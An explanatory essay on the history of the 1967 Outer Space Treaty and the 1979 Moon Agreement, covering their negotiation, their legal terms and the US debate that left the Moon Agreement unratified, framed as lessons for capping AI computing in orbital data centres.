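# The Moon Agreement, the Artemis Accords and what they teach about limiting AI computing in orbit

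## Background: the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and how treaties bind states

The Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords are attempts to set rules for what states and companies do on the Moon and elsewhere in space. The Moon Agreement, a 1979 United Nations treaty, binds the states that join it, but only 17 have, and none of the main launch powers is among them. The Artemis Accords of 2020 are a non-binding statement of principles written under American leadership. By late October 2026, 78 states had signed them, but China and Russia had not. Both texts build on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined and which supplies most of the basic law for anything in orbit today.

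A launch power is a state that can put objects into orbit, either itself or through its companies. A capable power is a state that can carry out the activity an agreement is meant to limit. A state is often both, but it may have excellent rockets and no advanced computer chips to put on them.

A Moon treaty is relevant to artificial intelligence because the computer chips that AI runs on can be put in orbit. An orbital data centre is a satellite, or group of satellites, carrying chips that do work now done in data centres on the ground. Solar panels power the chips, and radio or laser links carry the results back to Earth. The United States has already licensed up to a million such satellites.

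A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power that anyone may assemble, or use to train or run AI systems. The idea depends on the most powerful AI needing very large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count more easily than they can inspect software. If a cap covered only the ground, anyone able to put chips in orbit could avoid it, and the states best placed to do so are largely the ones that stayed out of the Moon Agreement.

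### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty binds a state because the state has consented to it, usually in two steps. First, a representative signs the treaty to show support. Under general treaty law, the state should then avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but the treaty's own rules do not apply to it until it ratifies. To ratify, the state completes whatever approval its constitution requires and gives a formal document to the depositary, the government or body that keeps the treaty's records. Under Article XIV of the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967), a state that had not signed by the time the treaty took effect can still accede, which has the same result as ratification but takes a single step.

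A state can take decades to ratify a treaty it has signed. Malaysia signed the Outer Space Treaty in February 1967 and ratified it on 21 October 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*. Latvia, which had never signed, acceded in May 2025, according to the Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Latvia officially joins the UN Outer Space Treaty* (2025). Shortly before that, the Secure World Foundation's *Growth of Committee membership and universalisation of the five United Nations treaties* (2025) counted 116 parties and 21 states that had signed but not ratified, including Iran, which has launched satellites on its own rockets. Latvia and Malaysia brought the number of parties to 118.

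A party can leave the Outer Space Treaty simply by giving written notice under Article XVI, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. The Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank lists no state that has done so.

A treaty cannot bind a state that never consented to it. The People's Republic of China put its first satellite into orbit in April 1970 but acceded to the Outer Space Treaty only on 30 December 1983, so a launch power operated outside the treaty for more than thirteen years. However, when states generally follow a rule in the belief that it is law, the rule can become customary international law and apply to non-parties too. This takes time and wide practice, and lawyers can argue for years over whether it has happened. Custom would be a poor basis for a numerical limit that a few states oppose.

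A non-binding text does not need ratification. Governments sign it or vote for it, and it takes effect as a political promise. A state that breaks the promise may damage its reputation, but it has not broken the law, and it can withdraw without a year's notice. Such texts still have legal uses. In December 1963, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles for space. Dembling and Arons (1967), lawyers at the American space agency NASA, wrote in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* that the declaration was not binding like a treaty but was evidence of what customary law required. Much of its wording went into the Outer Space Treaty about three years later.

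The Outer Space Treaty is binding, but it has no court or schedule of penalties, a weakness that The Space Review's *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty* stresses. A party in breach is legally answerable to the others, which has some value, but the other parties must press their claims themselves.

### Making the Outer Space Treaty

States drafted the Outer Space Treaty in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). The committee dates from 1958 and has one subcommittee for law and another for science and technology. In 1966 it had 28 members, but two of them, the United States and the Soviet Union, had decisive influence.

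President Johnson (1966) dated the start of progress to 7 May of that year, when he asked Arthur Goldberg, his ambassador to the UN, to open consultations. Goldberg submitted an American draft, the *Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966), on 16 June, and the Soviet Union submitted its own. The COPUOS Legal Subcommittee's *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966) records fifteen meetings on the two drafts between 12 July and 4 August. As their titles show, the American draft dealt with the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft dealt with outer space as a whole. The United States accepted the wider scope. If it had not, the treaty's rules might have applied to a base on the Moon but not to a satellite orbiting the Earth.

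Some points remained unresolved after the subcommittee's last meetings in September, and Dembling and Arons report that delegations dealt with them in bilateral negotiations and other talks around the General Assembly. Shortly before Johnson met the Soviet foreign minister on 10 October, Rostow told him in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that Soviet diplomats had brought Goldberg proposals that went "a long way to meet our requirements". Johnson announced an agreed text on 8 December, the General Assembly endorsed it unanimously on 19 December, and the treaty opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 27 January 1967. The text was agreed seven months after Johnson's instruction, and the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* attributes this speed partly to the two superpowers' willingness to press for acceptance.

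*The Province of All Mankind*, a history of space in American foreign policy, also credits developing countries with real influence on the final text. It describes the deeper quarrel in the talks as one between rich and poor states, with East and West closer together than the Cold War would suggest. But the other states shaped an agreement that the superpowers had already decided they wanted.

The treaty's entry-into-force clause, the rule on how many states must ratify before a treaty takes effect, reflected this. It required five ratifications, including those of the three depositaries, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. By Verdragenbank's dates, six other states (Bulgaria, Niger, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Finland and Sierra Leone) had ratified by mid-July 1967, but the treaty could not take effect without the depositaries. It entered into force on 10 October 1967,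 when the three handed in their ratifications together, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1968).

The states whose ratification the clause required were not exactly those that had launched satellites on their own rockets. Britain's ratification was required, though it had not yet done so. France had launched one in 1965, but the treaty took effect without France, which ratified it in 1970.

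The treaty's main prohibition, in Article IV, bars states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies. Sceptics quoted in *The Province of All Mankind* argue that neither superpower gave up much, because missiles on the ground delivered warheads more cheaply. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space free of weapons. Two days before the Soviet ambassador signed, the Soviet military successfully tested a system for sending a warhead part of the way round the Earth in orbit. Many scholars, according to the same history, think the powers would never have signed if weapons in space had been a practical option. Nobody can test that claim, but it is a reason to be cautious about using the treaty as a precedent. If the claim is right, the powers agreed to forgo something they had little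 use for, and they may have more use for AI computing.

### COPUOS and the rule of consensus

COPUOS is still the UN's main forum for space law, and it takes every decision by consensus, which Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, describes as "100 percent agreement". Any member, even one that has no rockets or has not joined the Outer Space Treaty, can therefore block any text. The Secure World Foundation found that 18 of the 104 members in 2025 were not parties to the treaty.

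Consensus was manageable when the committee had 28 members and the superpowers had the same aims. By 2026 it had 110 members. At its session that June, it could not agree to adopt its own report, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027. Martinez blames tension between the major powers, the growth in membership and a UN cash shortage that shortened the session by a day. One dispute was over whether documents should keep using the term "developing countries", which the United States had rejected in favour of "countries in special situations". Members still want to keep the consensus rule.

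The United States delegate told the legal subcommittee in April 2026 that "we do not need further legally binding agreements" on the fundamental issues of space activity, but offered to discuss non-binding principles, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Because COPUOS decides by consensus, it cannot agree on a new treaty on those issues while the United States holds that position, though states could still negotiate one elsewhere.

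A government can also decline to ratify a treaty, without legal penalty, even if its delegation accepted the text by consensus in the committee.

### Four rules that govern anything in orbit

Under Article I, all states are free to explore and use outer space, without discrimination and in accordance with international law. No state needs another's permission to put a satellite in orbit. A state that stays outside a compute cap therefore keeps this legal freedom. States can agree to limit their own use of it, as they did with nuclear weapons, but they cannot give it up on behalf of other states. The same article describes space as "the province of all mankind", to be used for the benefit of all countries. That phrase is older and vaguer than the Moon Agreement's common heritage principle, under which an area and its resources belong to no state.

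Article II forbids national appropriation, which means that no state may acquire any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. This rule covers orbits, and the major powers recently defended it against a claim by Colombia. When Colombia ratified the treaty in March 2024, fifty-seven years after signing it, it declared that its segment of the geostationary orbit was part of Colombia. (A satellite in this orbit, high above the equator, circles at the same rate as the Earth turns and so stays over one spot.) Germany, France, Canada, Britain, Japan and others objected in 2025. So did the United States in April and Russia in May, both citing Article II, as Verdragenbank records. Under the position they share, no country can own the orbits where data centres might go or bar data centres from the orbits above its territory.

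Article VI makes a state internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private bodies need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", so a government needs some system of licences, which can mean a new law. Malaysia, for example, told the legal subcommittee in 2026 that its space act had been in full force since January 2025, some ten months before it ratified the treaty. The treaty does not define "appropriate", which weakens the requirement. If a company has its headquarters in one country, launches from another and controls its satellites from a third, more than one government could plausibly be the appropriate one, and each might prefer that another did the supervising.

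Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space, much as a ship on the high seas stays under the law of its flag. Being in space does not change who owns the satellite either. Chips aboard an American-registered satellite therefore remain under American jurisdiction, and other states may not board, seize or regulate the satellite or its chips just because it passes over their territory. A state that accepted a compute cap would have the legal means to apply it to its own satellites in orbit, but not to satellites registered by a state that had refused.

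### What the treaty leaves open

Nothing in the treaty limits computing. The only cargo it bans from orbit is weapons of mass destruction, so it allows a satellite full of processors. Under Article XI, parties agree to inform the UN and the public of the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves each state much discretion over what to disclose. Article XII lets parties visit each other's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a basis of reciprocity and with advance notice, but it gives them no right to inspect satellites in orbit.

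Amending the treaty would not easily fill the gap. Under Article XV, an amendment takes effect once a majority of parties (today 60 of 118) have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. A party that opposed a limit on computing could remain bound by the original text.

The Space Review's essay argues that this looseness was deliberate, because powerful states wanted rules that would not constrain them as technology changed. That may well be right about the treaty's broad terms, but the essay relies on a general theory of how states behave and cites no negotiating records. For computing, the simpler explanation is that nobody in 1966 was thinking about it.

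Resources are a different case, because Article I gives every state the freedom to use the Moon, while Article II forbids any state to appropriate it. The text leaves unclear whether a state that digs up lunar ice and sells it is using the Moon or appropriating part of it. One can argue that Article II concerns territory, so ice belongs to whoever extracts it, as fish on the high seas belong to whoever catches them. One can also argue that Article II's ban on appropriation "by any other means" was meant to prevent this. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, the United States and the Soviet Union both upheld, in the years after 1967, a right to exploit the resources of the Moon and other bodies. Many poorer states had hoped for something else, and they sought it in a new treaty.

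## 1970 to 1979: how the Moon Agreement was negotiated and what it says

Work on a new treaty began in July 1970, a year after the first Moon landing, when Argentina gave the COPUOS legal subcommittee a draft agreement on the use of lunar resources. The draft declared those resources "the common heritage of mankind". The Argentine delegate, Aldo Cocca, had told the subcommittee in 1967 that mankind had become a subject of international law, with outer space as its common property. Later in 1967, Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed common heritage status for the deep seabed, and in 1970 the General Assembly unanimously agreed. Whoever exploits an area with this status must do so for everyone's benefit, with particular regard for developing countries.

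Egypt, India and the United States all supported the Argentine draft, according to *The Negotiation of the "Moon Agreement"* by Tuerk (2009), who took part in the talks as an Austrian delegate. The draft also took account of the rights of whoever did the work on the Moon, which makes American support less surprising. The Soviet Union submitted its own draft in 1971. It would have kept the Moon free of weapons and ruled out ownership of the surface and subsoil, but it omitted common heritage and any rule on commercial exploitation.

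### What the delegations disagreed about

In 1972 the subcommittee approved a preamble and 21 articles, but it could not agree on which celestial bodies the treaty should cover, who could use their resources, or what states had to disclose about their missions. All three issues were still open in April 1979, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its Eighteenth Session* (1979).

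The United States wanted the rules to extend to Mars, Venus and other bodies that robotic probes could soon reach, while the Soviet Union wanted a treaty about the Moon alone. Japan also thought it was too early to make rules for places scientists knew so little about. In 1972 the United States proposed that states give sixty days' notice of any mission, which the Soviet Union opposed. *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition* (Fukushima and Akiyama, 2026) traces both disputes through the meeting records.

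Delegates generally regarded resources as the key issue, but the superpowers had different objections. The Soviet Union rejected the common heritage principle itself. In a 1973 paper it argued that Soviet civil law did not contain the term "heritage", which could therefore have only a philosophical meaning. Soviet diplomats also refused to bring concepts from other branches of international law into space law. The United States could accept the principle but not a moratorium, meaning a ban on mining until states had agreed on rules for it. The General Assembly had already declared a moratorium for the deep seabed, which the United States and other industrialised countries did not consider binding.

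In 1973 India asked that nobody exploit lunar resources except under an international regime, which states had yet to create. Developing countries also wanted an international authority to act on mankind's behalf, like the one then being discussed for the seabed. An American proposal of 1972 would have postponed the matter until a third of the parties thought that practical use of the resources had begun or was likely to begin within two years. All the parties would then meet to negotiate how to share the benefits. In the meantime, use of the resources "should continue to be unimpeded".

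The developing countries' demands were part of a wider campaign. In May 1974 the General Assembly declared a New International Economic Order, a programme to change the rules of trade, finance and production that, in its supporters' view, kept former colonies at a disadvantage after independence. Kroiß's master's thesis, *Celestial Aspirations, Terrestrial Realities* (2026), treats the Moon Agreement as part of the same struggle over redistribution and control of resources. Many of the same states did make similar demands in both cases. But the link explains the later years of the negotiation better than its start, since Argentina's draft came four years before the declaration and had American support. The most stubborn opponent of common heritage was the Soviet Union, and Italy was among the states that spoke in favour of it in 1979, so the dispute did not divide neatly between rich and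 poor countries.

COPUOS grew from 24 members in 1959 to about 50 in 1979, and many of the new members were developing countries. Fukushima and Akiyama argue that this growth, combined with the consensus rule, allowed the committee to adopt the treaty "even without superpower support". The growth surely mattered, because the new members could refuse a treaty that left out common heritage and so press the superpowers for concessions. But the consensus rule also let the United States and the Soviet Union block any treaty that included common heritage.

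### The compromise of 1979

For years, hardly any delegation changed its position. In June 1975 COPUOS recommended two draft articles on resources to governments as a possible basis for compromise, but no delegation indicated that its position had changed, according to the US State Department's *Telegram 3110 From the Mission to the United Nations*.

In 1978 Tuerk submitted an informal Austrian draft of the whole treaty. It kept the common heritage principle but linked it to a regime that states would set up later, when they had a practical need for one. The subcommittee ran out of time that year and went through the draft article by article in the spring of 1979. Delegations put square brackets, the usual mark of disagreement, around the scope clause, all of Article 11 on resources and the treaty's title. Some delegations still wanted no provision on resources.

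The same meetings produced the wording that ended the dispute. A group of delegations proposed making the Moon and its resources common heritage, but added a clause saying that this principle "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement". If the other delegations tentatively agreed, the group's members would ask their governments for authority to accept the Austrian text without further substantial changes. Fukushima and Akiyama trace this compromise to a Brazilian proposal, while Tuerk credits the Austrian draft. Both may be right, because the new sentence replaced the first paragraph of Austria's Article 11 and left most of the rest unchanged.

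The added clause limits the meaning of "common heritage" on the Moon to what the Moon Agreement provides, so a state could accept the phrase without also accepting whatever it came to mean in the law of the sea. This partly answered the Soviet complaint about borrowed concepts, which presumably made it easier for Moscow to concede.

An informal working group open to every member of COPUOS reached consensus in four meetings between 26 June and 3 July 1979. *Political and security questions*, part of the United Nations yearbook for 1979, also records two understandings that the committee agreed on. The first was that common heritage applies to the other celestial bodies as well as the Moon. The second was that Article 7, under which states must avoid disrupting the lunar environment, does not prohibit mining but requires those who mine to keep the disruption to a minimum.

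The United States got the wide scope it had asked for. The Soviet Union avoided having to give advance notice of missions, since Article 5 requires information on a mission only as soon as possible after launch. The developing countries got their principle into a treaty, but they stopped insisting on a moratorium and left the sharing of benefits to later talks.

### What the launch powers accepted

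By the end of 1979, six states had put satellites into orbit on their own rockets: the Soviet Union, the United States, France, Japan, China and Britain. All except China were among the 38 sponsors of the resolution that commended the Moon Agreement. India, which first launched a satellite on its own rocket in 1980, was not a sponsor, although it had argued for common heritage since the early 1970s. The General Assembly's Special Political Committee adopted the resolution without a vote on 2 November, according to the UN General Assembly's *International Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1979). The full Assembly did the same on 5 December, so there is no vote count that shows China's position.

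Three of the sponsors recorded how they understood the text. The United States told the Special Political Committee that the agreement placed no moratorium on exploiting resources, and that states which had contributed directly to lunar exploration must receive special consideration when the parties shared the benefits. The Soviet Union called the text a balanced document that met the needs of all countries, whatever their level of development. Britain, whose concern was military, accepted the ban on "any other hostile act" on the understanding that it applied to the Moon and other celestial bodies, not to the Earth.

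The launch powers were not outvoted on the Moon Agreement, and the two superpowers publicly recommended it. But a delegation that joins a consensus is only declining to object. In its statement, the United States supported the text while giving its own interpretation of the most disputed part.

### Where the Moon Agreement applies

The first paragraph of Article 1 of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) applies the rules for the Moon to other celestial bodies in the solar system, "other than the earth", unless states bring specific rules into force for one of them. Under the second paragraph, references to the Moon include orbits around it and other trajectories to or around it.

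Together, these paragraphs cover spacecraft orbiting the Moon or Mars but not satellites orbiting the Earth, because the first paragraph excludes the Earth and the second adds only the paths to and around bodies already included. The Moon Agreement would therefore not cover a data centre in Earth orbit even if every state ratified it, though the Outer Space Treaty would still apply. The Agreement would cover a data centre orbiting the Moon, but only the parties would have to follow its rules.

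### Samples, mining and the promise of a regime

Article 6 allows parties to collect samples on the Moon and take them away for science. The samples stay at the disposal of the state that collected them, which should consider sharing a portion but need not. During scientific work, parties may also use lunar materials "in quantities appropriate for the support of their missions". Under this clause, a research station could presumably melt ice for drinking water and perhaps make rocket fuel for the trip home. The treaty does not define when supporting a mission becomes mining.

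Article 11 deals with resources more generally. After the paragraph on common heritage, it repeats the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation. Paragraph 3 goes further and bars any state, organisation, company or individual from owning the Moon's surface, its subsurface or its "natural resources in place".

Resources "in place" are those still in the ground, so the paragraph leaves open who owns ice or metal after somebody has dug it up. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page, *Moon Agreement*, omits the words "in place", which makes the ban appear to cover extracted material too.

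In paragraph 5 the parties undertake to establish an international regime to govern the exploitation of resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The paragraph leaves the terms of that regime to later negotiation and does not itself create an organisation, a licensing system, fees or a voting rule. It also does not specify who decides that mining is about to become feasible, whereas the American proposal of 1972 had given that decision to a third of the parties. A party that refused to negotiate would break its promise, but parties that negotiated honestly and failed to agree probably would not. The treaty has no default rules for that case.

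Paragraph 7 lists four main purposes for the regime. Few governments would object to the first three, which are safe and orderly development of the resources, rational management of them, and more opportunities to use them. The fourth is an equitable sharing of the benefits among all the parties, with special consideration for the needs of developing countries and the efforts of countries that have contributed directly or indirectly to exploring the Moon.

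Equitable therefore need not mean equal. Tuerk considers this a balanced definition because it recognises the states that do the exploring. But the paragraph does not specify how to weigh their contributions against the needs of poor countries, so both groups could read it as promising them a large share. The delegations left that question to whoever would negotiate the regime.

### Whether mining must wait for the regime

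The treaty does not state plainly what parties may do before the regime exists. Some readers have reasonably interpreted it as imposing a moratorium until then. Article 6 expressly permits two uses of lunar materials, scientific sampling and mission support, and there would be little reason to list these if parties could already take whatever they liked. Paragraph 8 of Article 11 adds that all activities involving resources must be compatible with Article 6 and with the purposes of the future regime. A mining company could hardly satisfy a duty to share benefits equitably before anyone had agreed on the shares. *UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (L5 News, 1982) reported that American critics in business and science went further, charging that the treaty would have prohibited commercial development in space.

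Under the opposite reading, there is no ban because no clause imposes one. India had asked for a ban in 1973, so the negotiators knew how to write one, but the final text does not contain it. Paragraph 4 of Article 11 gives parties a right to use the Moon, and paragraph 3 forbids ownership only of resources in place. The committee's understanding on Article 7 also implies that exploitation is lawful, since it describes how states should carry it out, although that description could refer to mining under the later regime.

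The states' own statements also suggest that the agreement contains no moratorium. Before the Assembly adopted the text, the United States denied that it imposed one. Tuerk recalls that the developing countries stopped insisting on a moratorium once the compromise had tied common heritage to a future regime. In 2008 a group of parties declared jointly that the agreement does not prohibit the commercialisation of lunar resources, provided that exploitation is compatible with common heritage. These states had accepted the treaty and might have been expected to defend a ban if they thought it contained one.

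Under the general law of treaties, lawyers may consult the negotiating history when a text is ambiguous. Here the history favours the reading without a moratorium, so the critics were probably wrong that the Agreement prohibited mining. They had a better case that it left mining companies uncertain. The ownership rules in paragraph 3 are "without prejudice" to the future regime, so the parties could later impose fees on a mine that was already working or claim a share of its benefits. Not knowing the terms in advance may deter investors almost as much as a ban would.

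### Inspection, review and the five ratifications

Article 15 gives parties a stronger right of inspection than the Outer Space Treaty, which allows visits on a basis of reciprocity. Parties must open all their vehicles, equipment and installations on the Moon to any other party that gives reasonable advance notice. A party may inspect alone, with another party's help or through UN procedures. Most would need help, since few states can reach the Moon by themselves. Article 1 counts lunar orbits as part of the Moon, so the right arguably extends to spacecraft in those orbits.

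A party that suspects a breach can request consultations, and the other party must enter into them without delay. If these fail, either can ask the UN Secretary-General for assistance without the other's consent. But the treaty gives neither the Secretary-General nor any court the power to impose a settlement.

Under Article 18, the General Assembly was to put the question of reviewing the treaty on its provisional agenda ten years after the treaty took effect. The parties can also hold a review conference at any time after the first five years if a third of them request it and a majority agree. With 17 parties, six must request it and nine must agree. The conference must consider how to carry out the promise in Article 11.5, based on the common heritage principle and taking new technology into account.

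Only parties to the treaty have the right to vote at this conference. A launch power that wanted a say in the mining rules would have to join first, accepting the principle and the duty to negotiate before it knew what it would have to give up. A government might still join early to shape the rules. It could also stay out, keep its freedom under the Outer Space Treaty and wait to see what rules the parties agreed on, which carried little risk as long as nobody was mining the Moon.

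The entry-into-force clause, Article 19, did not change that calculation. It required ratification by any five states, whereas the Outer Space Treaty had named particular states that had to ratify. Tuerk explains that the negotiators thought five ratifications enough because they saw the Moon Agreement as an objective regime, valid for all states whether or not they joined. That was optimistic, because if the launch powers did not ratify, the negotiators could only hope that the rules would become customary law.

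The five ratifications needed came slowly. The Philippines ratified in May 1981, Uruguay and Chile in November 1981, the Netherlands in February 1983 and Austria on 11 June 1984, according to the UN's registration notice, *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* (1979). The Moon Agreement entered into force thirty days later, on 11 July 1984. None of the five countries had ever launched a satellite on its own rocket. A clause requiring the superpowers' ratification would have given the treaty's supporters a reason to secure it first, but it would not have made the superpowers ratify, and the treaty might never have taken effect.

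The UN's treaty record, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, lists only 11 signatories and 17 parties. Of the 38 states that sponsored the resolution in 1979, ten are parties today. The sponsors that have not joined include Argentina, which started the process, and Brazil and Egypt, which also argued for common heritage. India signed the treaty but has not ratified it.

These states had no large space industry to protect from the mining rules, so hostility from launch powers cannot be the whole explanation. Tuerk's explanation is that enthusiasm for exploiting the Moon faded soon after 1979. This fits these states well, because ratification takes a government time and effort, and there was no lunar wealth to share. It fits the United States less well, because the treaty's opponents there took the prospect of space industry seriously enough to campaign against ratification.

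## After 1980: why the launch powers stayed out

To join the Moon Agreement, the United States needed the president's signature and then the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but it got neither. Jimmy Carter, who was president when the treaty opened for signature in December 1979, left office thirteen months later without deciding whether to sign, and Ronald Reagan let the matter drop.

### The L5 Society's campaign

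Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer working for the L5 Society, warned a House subcommittee against the draft Moon Agreement on 6 September 1979, three months before the General Assembly adopted it (Ratiner 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*). The society was a group of about 4,000 people who wanted humans to live and work in space. (L5 is a point in the Moon's orbit where a colony could hold its position with little fuel.) Until January 1977, Ratiner had been the chief American negotiator on deep-sea mining at the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, where states had spent years trying to turn the idea of common heritage into working rules for the seabed. He drew most of his case against the Moon Agreement from that experience.

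Ratiner had also represented Kennecott Copper (Multinational Monitor, 1980), which was interested in mining the seabed. He told the Senate in July 1980 that he did not then represent any ocean-mining company and that the society had taken no corporate money for this campaign (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *The Moon Treaty*, hearing record, 1980). The society's president said that members had given tens of thousands of dollars themselves. A Kennecott executive, Marne Dubs, also testified against the treaty, for the American Mining Congress, a trade association. The society and the mining industry wanted the same outcome, but that does not show that the industry was behind the campaign.

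Some of the early criticism was imprecise. Hudson (1979), in *Whose Moon Is It?*, wrote that COPUOS had said private firms could not mine the Moon, then conceded that it had perhaps not said so "in that many words". Dula, a Houston attorney, called the treaty one of the most far-reaching international agreements ever written, because it would control what American citizens and companies did on every celestial body except the Earth. Menter (1980), in *Commercial Space Activities*, argued that the treaty expanded principles the United States had already accepted in the Outer Space Treaty. Menter was right about most of the 21 articles, but the critics worried mainly about Article 11, on resources.

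L5 News' *Moon Treaty Update* (1980) reported that by March 1980 five members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from both parties, including its chairman, Frank Church, had expressed serious reservations about the treaty's chances. Howard Cannon, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, had ordered three studies of the treaty to prepare for hearings.

### The government's case at the hearings

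A subcommittee led by Adlai Stevenson of Illinois held the hearings on 29 and 31 July 1980. Stevenson asked the State Department's legal adviser, Roberts Owen, whether the department had a position on the treaty. Owen said it did not. Several agencies were studying the treaty together because it had become controversial, and he expected no decision until 1981.

Owen nevertheless interpreted the treaty as requiring the United States to give up very little. The parties would have to negotiate in good faith about a mining regime, which he estimated would happen some 15 to 30 years later, but a party that disliked the result could reject it and mine anyway. He thought even the clause on equitable sharing let the United States alone decide how to share the benefits of its own mining. If he was right, the developing countries had won almost nothing in nine years of negotiation, and they are unlikely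 to have read the clause that way.

Neil Hosenball made the most positive case for the Moon Agreement. He was NASA's general counsel and had led the American delegation when COPUOS reached consensus in 1979. He argued that the agreement gave miners more certainty than the Outer Space Treaty did, and he compared it with the law on American public land. Under that law, a prospector stakes out a promising area, files its location with a central office and keeps the claim by working it, without owning the land. Article 9 of the agreement would let a state set up a station on as much ground as the station needed, provided it told the UN Secretary-General where the station was. Article 8 would forbid others to interfere. Hosenball said these rules together gave a mining company the equivalent of an exclusive privilege to mine the site.

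Senator Harrison Schmitt of New Mexico, a geologist who had walked on the Moon in 1972, did not accept the comparison. Investors in a mine need to know that it has enough ore for decades of work, but the treaty forbids anyone to own resources still in the ground. Schmitt asked what would stop a rival from landing nearby and taking the ore the first company was counting on. Hosenball replied that a company working an area would have a "de facto claim" to it.

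Ratiner answered this in writing after the hearing, pointing out that the duty not to interfere protects a newcomer as much as the first arrival, and that maritime law uses the same principle for areas where nobody has exclusive rights. His argument was the stronger one. Article 9 also prohibits stations from impeding free access to all areas of the Moon, which is difficult to reconcile with an exclusive mining claim.

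Hosenball argued more convincingly that the United States would gain from the rest of the treaty, which would oblige the Soviet Union to report its missions, avoid interfering with others and help astronauts in danger, as the United States already expected to do. Ratiner's office reviewed these benefits one by one and found that earlier space treaties already provided most of them in weaker form.

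Under questioning, Hosenball also said that he knew of no outside advisory group that had worked with the delegation, and that none of the negotiators had mining experience. The American delegation to the seabed talks did have industry advisers. Hosenball doubted that such advisers would have changed the Moon Agreement, though they might at least have warned him how industry would react to the text.

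### Ratiner's case against it

Ratiner also answered Owen's legal reading, but his main argument was that it would matter little in practice. Most of the parties writing the mining rules would be developing countries that had spent twelve years defining common heritage in the seabed talks. In those talks, he said, "rational management" had come to mean limits on production, to protect developing countries that mined the same metals on land, and "equitable sharing" had come to mean taxes on profits and the compulsory transfer of technology. He expected the same governments to interpret both phrases that way in Article 11.

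He concluded that the treaty would stop lunar mining even if it contained no moratorium, because no company would put a billion dollars or more into a mine before it knew the terms. He also concluded that the option of leaving later was of little use, because a government that found it embarrassing not to sign in 1980 would find it far more embarrassing to withdraw once the organisation was operating.

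Owen thought the seabed was a poor guide. NASA expected lunar material to be useful mainly for building things in space, so it might never compete with developing countries' mines. He suggested Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites, as a model for the lunar regime. Intelsat had given the United States a large say because the country had the technology. Ratiner replied that states had created Intelsat before the developing countries organised themselves as a bloc, and that it did not deal in anything those countries sold.

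Both men were forecasting a conference decades away, and it has still not met. Ratiner was probably too confident that developing countries would outvote everyone else, since space law had always been made by consensus and a regime without the launch powers would have had nothing to regulate. The State Department had gathered some evidence of the treaty's likely effect on investors by asking major aerospace and mining companies and trade associations for their views. About half of those that replied thought the treaty would keep private enterprise from exploiting space resources. The other half could accept it if the United States attached the formal interpretations proposed by a section of the American Bar Association, including one that ruled out a moratorium. There was apparently little support for ratifying the text as it stood.

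Such interpretations depended partly on whether other states had accepted the American view. Hosenball stressed that nobody had contradicted the American statements that the treaty imposed no moratorium. Ratiner cited a speech in the General Assembly's Special Political Committee by Indonesia's delegate, who had described what states could do before the regime existed and mentioned only scientific investigation. The speech suggests that the Americans and Indonesians understood the agreement differently, though it did not directly contradict the American statements.

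Ratiner proposed that the United States go back to COPUOS and ask for a protocol (a supplementary treaty) defining "common heritage" as free access for whoever came first, subject to safety and environmental rules. Stevenson asked whether other states would ever agree. Ratiner said they would not in the foreseeable future, but that trying would settle the argument about what they thought the phrase meant. He added that the best outcome for business would be to "kill this treaty dead".

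### How the matter lapsed

Carter lost the election in November 1980, before the agencies had finished their study. Officials and congressional sources cited in L5 News (1982) said the treaty was a "dead issue" under Reagan. He did not plan to submit it to the Senate, and the Senate never voted on it. The same sources agreed that the Foreign Relations Committee would have rejected the treaty if he had submitted it.

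The same article says the Carter administration had favoured the treaty. Owen's testimony didn't go that far, although he said the agencies were checking whether the recent criticism should change "the original feeling about the treaty". The officials who negotiated it clearly wanted it. L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980) reports that NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, described his own attitude as "massive indifference".

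### The other launch powers

The American debate left a long public record. The evidence for the other launch powers consists mostly of which of them signed and a few remarks by outsiders, so their reasons must largely be inferred.

The Soviet Union's objections before 1979 are well documented. Besides its complaint that "heritage" was not a legal term, Owen told the senators in his written answers that in 1976 it refused to let any body that guided space activities have what its delegate called a "supra-State nature". He thought that by 1980 Moscow regarded common heritage as a political concept with no specific legal content. That would explain why the Soviet Union could join the consensus, but not why it then failed to sign. It may have seen no point in opening its lunar equipment to inspection under a treaty that the United States had not joined. The American Institute of Aeronautics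 and Astronautics reasoned similarly, telling the subcommittee that there was no hurry to sign unless the Soviet Union would sign at the same time.

China had no part in drafting the Moon Agreement. It became an observer at COPUOS only in the summer of 1979, during the session that completed the treaty. In December 1983, China acceded to the Outer Space Treaty but not to the Moon Agreement, which had been open for four years. This looks like a deliberate choice, but the reasons are unknown.

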